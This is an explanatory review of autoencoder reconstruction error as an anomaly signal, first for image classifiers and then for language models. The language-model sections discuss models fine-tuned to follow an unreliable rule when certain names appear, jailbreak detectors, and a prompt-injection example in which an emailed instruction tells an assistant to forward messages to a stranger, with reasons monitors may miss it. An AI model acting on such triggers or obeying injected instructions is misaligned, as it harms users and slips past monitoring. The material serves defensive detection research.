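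The researchers link this pattern to the geometry of the penultimate layer. In VGG-13, but not in the transformers, the average activations of each class align closely with the output weights for that class. Perhaps the class scores of VGG-13 already contain most of the useful information in its activations, so a residual adds less. But the residual also outperformed energy on all three convolutional networks in the ViM tests, so the type of network alone does not determine which signal works better.

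PCA's reconstruction error worked better as a warning when the researchers fitted a separate PCA to each class and used the one for the predicted class. This beat ordinary PCA in all 32 comparisons on the convolutional networks and 26 of 32 on the transformers. Separate PCAs probably help because they cover less of the space between classes.

Neither benchmark tests a neural autoencoder's reconstruction error. Zhou's detector includes an autoencoder, but Zhou did not compare the detector with energy, nearest neighbours or ViM. In the medical tests by Di Salvo and colleagues, plain PCA had a higher average AUROC than the autoencoder's plain reconstruction error. So there is no good evidence that replacing ViM's PCA with an autoencoder would improve ViM, although the substitution is easy to try.

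### What an autoencoder adds in READ

Jiang, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *READ*, provide the most direct test of adding an autoencoder to a classifier's own signals. Their autoencoder copies the photograph x as x̂. The detector then runs both through the classifier and compares their penultimate activations, h(x) and h(x̂):

d = (h(x) − h(x̂))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − h(x̂))

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class, so d is a squared Mahalanobis distance. A difference in the grass behind a dog affects d only if it changes the activations. Kühne and colleagues similarly compared a network's predicted classes for an input and its copy, but their comparison gives a yes-or-no answer, while d is a graded score.

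READ adds d to the squared Mahalanobis distance between h(x) and the nearest class average. A second version uses a retrained classifier and squared Euclidean distances for both terms. The table shows averages over nine OOD datasets, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

| Score | Original classifier, AUROC / FPR95 | Retrained classifier, AUROC / FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest class | 90.2% / 46.3% | 97.2% / 13.7% |
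| Reconstruction | 75.4% / 55.3% | 59.1% / 78.7% |
| Both | 90.8% / 37.6% | 97.5% / 12.4% |

Reconstruction error was a weaker signal than class distance for both classifiers. Adding it to class distance still cut FPR95 by 8.7 points for the original classifier, so it caught some images that class distance had missed. It cut FPR95 by only 1.3 points for the retrained classifier, whose class distance was already very good.

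Jiang and colleagues also tried to correct the autoencoder's low errors on simple images. They measured each image's complexity by how much a lossless compression program could shrink it, and halved d only if the complexity fell within the middle 90% of values for the training images. This raised the AUROC for the original classifier from 90.8% to 92.3% and lowered FPR95 from 37.6% to 33.3%. Part of this gain comes from the complexity measure, which is another OOD signal and needs no autoencoder.

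Adding a step that slightly changes each input to make it look more familiar brought the full method to an AUROC of 93.4% and an FPR95 of 28.5%. Energy had an AUROC of 90.7% and an FPR95 of 38.3% on the same tests. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the full method reached an AUROC of 84.9%, barely above the 84.5% for the Mahalanobis distance alone.

READ did worst on unfamiliar images that resemble the training images in style and complexity. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, its AUROC was 79.2% on CIFAR-100, against 87.1% for energy, and 80.7% on photographs of places, against 89.7%. Its largest gains over the other methods came on cropped or shrunken versions of larger photographs, where processing artefacts may have made detection easier. An engineer who mainly expects new objects in otherwise ordinary photographs would have done better with energy.

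### What each signal costs

The computing resources each signal needs depend on the size of the network and its training set. The table gives rough figures for a classifier with 2,048 penultimate activations, 1,000 classes and 1.28 million training images. The autoencoder compresses the activations to 1,024 numbers and then 256, and its decoder expands them back to 1,024 and then 2,048.

| Signal | Preparation | Numbers stored | Multiplications per image |
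|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | None | None | Almost none |
| Nearest neighbours, exact search | Record activations | 2.6 billion | 2.6 billion |
| ViM with 1,000 PCA directions | Record activations, fit PCA | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |
| Autoencoder on activations | Record activations, train a network | 4.7 million | 4.7 million |

A ResNet-50 uses roughly 4 billion multiplications per image, so both ViM and a small autoencoder add very little delay. Wang, Li and colleagues point out that ViM needs about as much computation as the classifier's final layer. An exact nearest-neighbour search needs much more computation, and its stored activations take up about 10 gigabytes.

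Engineers can reduce the computation that nearest-neighbour search needs. Sun and colleagues note that approximate search takes milliseconds even among billions of images. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) measures nearest-neighbour distance at each position in images of roads, which multiplies the number of searches. The method still worked well with only a sample of the stored activations, provided the sample was large enough.

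An autoencoder that copies photographs takes far more computation than one that copies activations. The READ autoencoder trained for 2,000 epochs, ten times as many as the retrained classifier. Each new image needs one pass through the autoencoder and two through the classifier. The step that changes the input adds a gradient calculation and another pass.

None of the four signals in the table needs class labels beyond those used to train the classifier. READ needs them to calculate an average for each class, and Zhou's detector needs them too. Nearest-neighbour search is the only one of the four that must keep a record of individual training examples, which may be a problem if the data are private. PCA and the autoencoder don't need the training data once they are fitted.

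An autoencoder is also harder to set up. Its code length, architecture and stopping point are all hard to choose from familiar data alone. Energy has nothing to tune, and ViM's results changed little when the number of PCA directions varied widely. An autoencoder's results may also change with the random seed, whereas PCA gives the same surface every time.

### When an autoencoder is worth training

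Reconstruction error has its clearest advantage over softmax confidence and energy when the monitored network has no class probabilities, such as one that outputs a steering angle or a temperature. Those two signals are then unavailable, as is the half of ViM that uses class scores, but reconstruction error still works, as it did on Pomerleau's vehicle. The PCA residual, the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours also work on such networks, so the lack of class scores is a reason to use the activations but not, by itself, a reason to train an autoencoder.

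An autoencoder also has an advantage when the familiar data follow a curved surface that PCA fits badly. In tests by Ndiour and colleagues, kernel PCA, which is nonlinear but not an autoencoder, did much better than PCA at an early layer, showing how much a nonlinear method can gain. Nearest neighbours can also follow a curved surface but require storing and searching the training activations, so the autoencoder is most attractive when either is impractical.

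For an ordinary image classifier, energy and the PCA residual are sensible first signals to try because they take little effort to set up. An engineer can then train a small autoencoder on the same activations and compare all three on held-out familiar inputs and on the kinds of shifted inputs the network is likely to receive. The autoencoder is worth keeping if, at the same false-alarm rate, it catches inputs that the other two miss. Softmax confidence is a better starting point for catching wrong answers on familiar inputs.

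## Does the method work on large language models?

Researchers have rarely tested reconstruction error directly on large language models, and nobody appears to have shown that it reliably flags false answers. The best results come from detecting prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests, but that detector also relies on labelled examples. Most related studies measure other properties of a model's activations.

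### What changes with language models

Developers train large language models on trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and mostly do not publish that text. An engineer therefore usually can't train an autoencoder on the model's training data, or even check whether a prompt resembles it. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) note that it is hard to say what is out-of-distribution for such a model. They ran some of their tests on a small model whose training text they controlled.

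A language model computes a separate representation of each token at every layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so it turns a 500-token prompt into 16,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. The engineer has to choose a layer and then combine the tokens' reconstruction errors by taking their average or maximum, as with positions in an image.

Errors are also harder to define for language models than for classifiers. A classifier gives one label, while a language model may write three paragraphs with one false date. Researchers have to decide whether that counts as a wrong answer before they can calculate an AUROC for error detection.

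Language models get many ordinary questions wrong. In tests by Suresh and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B answered 66.7% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. Exam questions are a familiar kind of text, so even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would probably miss most of the questions the model got wrong.

A warning that an input is far from the training distribution can still be useful if the engineer chooses a narrower reference set, such as the data used for fine-tuning (a later, smaller round of training) or a set of prompts on which people have checked the model's answers. Suppose a bank trains an autoencoder on the activations from a year of customers' questions. A request for a poem would then have a high error because it is unlike those questions, although the model may have been trained on thousands of poems. The warning means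 that nobody has checked the model on such requests, which is a good reason for caution but weak evidence of a mistake.

### One error for each token and layer

Most work on copying a language model's activations uses sparse autoencoders, which SAID also uses on image classifiers. Suresh and colleagues train theirs on the activation vector x of one token at one layer:

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

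The Llama autoencoder encodes 4,096 activations in a latent code z with 65,536 entries. A code this wide could copy any set of activations, so the second part of the loss penalizes each active entry. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same balance between accurate reconstruction and sparse codes.

The sparsity penalty causes some reconstruction error even on familiar tokens. Suppose an activation has length 3 along a direction that one dictionary entry represents exactly, and the penalty's weight λ is 1. If the entry's coefficient is z, the loss is (3 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 2.5, so the reconstruction is too short by 0.5.

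Researchers train sparse autoencoders mainly to interpret models, because single entries in their encodings often correspond to recognisable concepts. Ready-made ones exist for several models, and each gives a reconstruction error for every token without further training. However, an early test revealed a drawback.

### When only the autoencoder is out of distribution

In a stress test posted on an online forum in 2024, researchers ran sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers, on 1,024-token passages of web text. The autoencoders had been trained on the same kind of text, but in passages of only 128 tokens. Reconstruction error stayed normal up to about token 128 and then rose sharply, much more in the early layers than in the late ones. In the last layer, the reconstructions stayed fairly good up to about token 200.

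GPT-2 had been trained on passages of up to 1,024 tokens, so an alarm on the later tokens would indicate a gap in the autoencoder's training, not that GPT-2 was outside its own training distribution. The high error at the first layer probably arises because GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position, and the autoencoder was never trained on the vectors for positions beyond 128.

This problem can affect any ready-made autoencoder whose training text is narrower than the model's. The one for Llama was trained on chat conversations, so code or a legal contract might have a high error only because such text is rare in chats. An engineer can reduce the problem by training the autoencoder on the reference set, using texts as long as those the model will receive. The engineer can also check whether the model's predictions get worse where the error rises.

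The same researchers tested whether reconstruction error differed between GPT-2's right and wrong answers. They asked the model to predict the last word of each of 1,000 passages, and it was correct 26.6% of the time. In their plots, reconstruction error had roughly the same distribution whether the prediction was right or wrong. They did not calculate an AUROC, and GPT-2 is a very weak model by current standards, but this is one of the few direct comparisons between reconstruction error and a language model's mistakes.

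### Typing errors in a small model

Suresh and colleagues avoided the mismatch by training a small version of GPT-2 and its sparse autoencoders on the same text, a collection of simple stories with practically no typing errors. They then added errors, such as swapped letters, to some of the words. Their score for a token combines two signals:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training text, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which entry i is active. The second term is large when rare entries are active. For example, an entry with activation 1 adds 4.6 if it is active on 1% of training examples, and nothing if it is active on half. The team calls F an energy score, but it is unrelated to the energy of a classifier's outputs.

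The table gives the AUROC for telling altered stories from clean ones. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is.

| Score | Errors in 20% of words | Errors in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Combined score F | 81.5% | 99.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 76.2% | 98.2% |
| Entropy | 57.3% | 78.4% |

The combined score did best, but reconstruction error may have contributed little to it. The first term is reconstruction error divided by the median, so it is about 1 for a typical token, while the average score was 527.9 on clean stories and 568.7 on stories with errors in half the words. Unless a few tokens had very large reconstruction errors, nearly all of the score came from the second term. The team reports that reconstruction error rose too but gives no AUROC for it alone.

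The choice of layer hardly mattered in this test because the eight layers largely agreed on which stories to flag, unlike the layers of many image classifiers. However, errors in 80% of words made this an easy case, and layers may disagree more about subtle changes.

On Llama 3.1 8B, the average score rose from 771.8 on clean stories to 858.9 on stories with errors in 80% of words. However, the scores of clean and altered stories overlapped more than in the small model. Suresh and colleagues suggest that Llama had probably seen many typing errors in training.

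Typing errors in 5% of the words of MMLU questions reduced Llama's accuracy from 66.7% to 51.0%. If half the questions were clean and half had such errors, a perfect detector of typing errors would catch about 60% of Llama's mistakes, but Llama would have answered 51% of the flagged questions correctly. The team found that more code entries became active as errors were added, but did not test whether this identified the individual questions that Llama got wrong.

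### Models trained to behave differently for some names

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested whether they could detect from a model's activations that it had switched to an unusual way of answering. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on questions that mention a person's name. The models learned to answer correctly when the name was one of 16 in the "Alice" role, and to follow an unreliable rule when it was one of 16 others in the "Bob" role.

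The detectors learned only from easy questions with four of the Alice names. The test used hard questions with 12 new Alice names and 12 new Bob names, and a detector had to give the Bob questions higher scores. An earlier version used only the names Alice and Bob, and a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 95%. But EleutherAI, the research group behind both versions, points out that a detector could score perfectly on that version just by recognising the name.

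None of the detectors used reconstruction error. The table shows the average AUROC of some of them over the question sets.

| Detector | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance of the activations | 81.6% | 74.1% |
| Local outlier factor of the activations | 84.6% | 76.2% |
| Local outlier factor of estimated effects on the answer | 85.0% | 73.0% |
| New entries in a sparse autoencoder's code | not tested | 73.7% |
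| Quantum entropy, which also uses unlabelled test questions | 93.6% | 79.1% |

The local outlier factor is high when an input has fewer close neighbours than its neighbours do. The third row applies this factor to estimates of how much the answer would change if parts of the activations were replaced. The sparse autoencoder detector counts the code entries that are active on a test question but were not active on any trusted question.

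Scores varied widely between tasks. On the five kinds of arithmetic, the average detector scored between 86% and 97% for both models. On questions about city populations, it scored 90.9% for Mistral but 49.4% for Llama, although Llama had learned the unreliable rule. On judging a text's sentiment, its score was close to chance for both models.

Across tasks and layers, the sparse autoencoder detector's results had a correlation of 0.99 with those of the Mahalanobis distance, so different ways of analyzing the activations mostly picked up the same differences. Reconstruction error might well have followed the same pattern, though the residual could still contain something new.

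These scores also measure how well a method detects the use of the unreliable rule, which is different from detecting mistakes because that rule sometimes gives the right answer. For Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 82.8% on questions where both rules gave the same answer and 79.0% where they differed, so it was no better at flagging the Bob questions when the rule led to a wrong answer.

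When EleutherAI plotted Mistral's layer 16 activations for the population questions, one direction separated the Bob questions from the Alice questions, and another separated hard Alice questions from the easy ones used for training. A detector that responds to both directions will also flag some hard questions that the model answers in the normal way.

### Unusual behaviour with ordinary activations

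A researcher who replied to the 2024 stress test objected that a model can behave unusually without having unusual activations. It may apply a familiar process to a new situation where that process is wrong. Suppose an assistant has learned to follow instructions, and an email it is summarising contains an instruction to forward all messages to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, its activations may look much like those for any other instruction. An autoencoder would then reconstruct them well, just as an image autoencoder may reconstruct a new combination of familiar strokes.

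The sentiment results of Johnston and colleagues fit this objection. The models clearly answered differently for the two kinds of name, yet most detectors failed. EleutherAI's plots of the sentiment activations showed no separation between the two kinds of question at layer 16, and only a little at layer 28. But the best detector for Mistral reached 76.0%, so the activations contained some trace of the difference, and better detectors might find more of it. The objection means that a low error is poor evidence that a model is behaving normally, but it does not rule out the method.

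### Harmful prompts

The strongest results for reconstruction error come from Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model answer a harmful request that it would normally refuse. The models in this study accept images as well as text. A linear classifier at each layer estimates the probability that the input is unsafe. An autoencoder then reconstructs the list of these probabilities, and the detector flags the input if the reconstruction error is large.

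The autoencoder was trained on 320 safe inputs and no jailbreaks, but the layer classifiers were trained on 100 pairs of safe and openly harmful inputs, so the complete detector needs labelled examples of harm. The table gives the average AUROC over six kinds of jailbreak for this detector and two earlier ones that also use the model's internal signals.

| Model | Autoencoder system | HiddenDetect | GradSafe |
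|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 98.2% | 82.3% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 98.4% | 77.5% | 94.1% |
| CogVLM | 97.1% | 82.9% | 64.4% |

The team also removed each stage in turn. Without the autoencoder, they flagged an input if any layer's probability was above the 95th percentile for safe inputs, and the AUROC fell to between 85.7% and 87.5%. The autoencoder therefore added about ten points over this simple rule, although PCA or the Mahalanobis distance might have added as much. Without the layer classifiers, the autoencoder reconstructed the raw activations of all layers, and this version performed worst. This was a hard test, since 320 examples are very few for a vector of more than 100,000 numbers.

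*JailDAM* (2025) also trains an autoencoder only on safe inputs, but it uses features derived from separate text and image embeddings. Its error therefore measures how unusual a prompt is rather than how the monitored model processes it.

Reconstruction error could miss a difference that a simpler detector catches. *The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) takes the activations of 200 safe prompts, finds the direction along which they vary most, and measures the angle between that direction and each new prompt's activations. Prompts with unusually large or small angles get high scores. On six versions of two very small models, the scores separated harmful prompts from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 93.7% to 96.4%.

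In one of the models, the average angle was about 1.82 radians for safe prompts and 1.34 for harmful ones. If a detector reconstructed activations using only that direction, its relative reconstruction error (the length of the residual divided by the activation's norm) would be the sine of the angle. The sine is about 0.97 for both averages, so the error would barely distinguish them.

Detectors may also do well on harmful prompts partly because the safe prompts in the test are easy to tell apart from them. Liang and colleagues and Llorente-Saguer both took their safe and harmful test inputs from different collections, so a detector may partly respond to differences in style. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tested a score based on how the model's uncertainty changes from layer to layer. The score separated harmful prompts from routine requests better than from harmless prompts on sensitive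 subjects. A test is therefore more informative if it includes harmless but alarming questions, such as a nurse asking about a fatal dose.

### False answers

There is even less evidence on false answers than on harmful prompts. Most detectors that use activations to find false answers learn from labelled examples. *HalluSAE* (2026), for instance, uses a sparse autoencoder's code entries, not its reconstruction error, to find false statements. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) trains small classifiers on the activations at each layer and finds that a linear one can pick out false answers.

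This success does not extend to reconstruction error. A model's ordinary text contains both true and false statements. If the two differ along one direction in the activations, an autoencoder trained on that text learns to reconstruct variation along that direction. The residual then contains little of the difference, while a classifier trained on labeled statements can detect it directly. An autoencoder trained only on true statements might do better, but someone would have to label the statements first.

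Even detectors trained on a language model's activations may add little to the information in its output. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a strong detector from output-side information, then added the activations, which raised the AUROC by about 0.4 percentage points on open-ended questions and 3.9 on multiple-choice ones. Reconstruction error reduces the same activations to a single number without labels, so it would probably add less.
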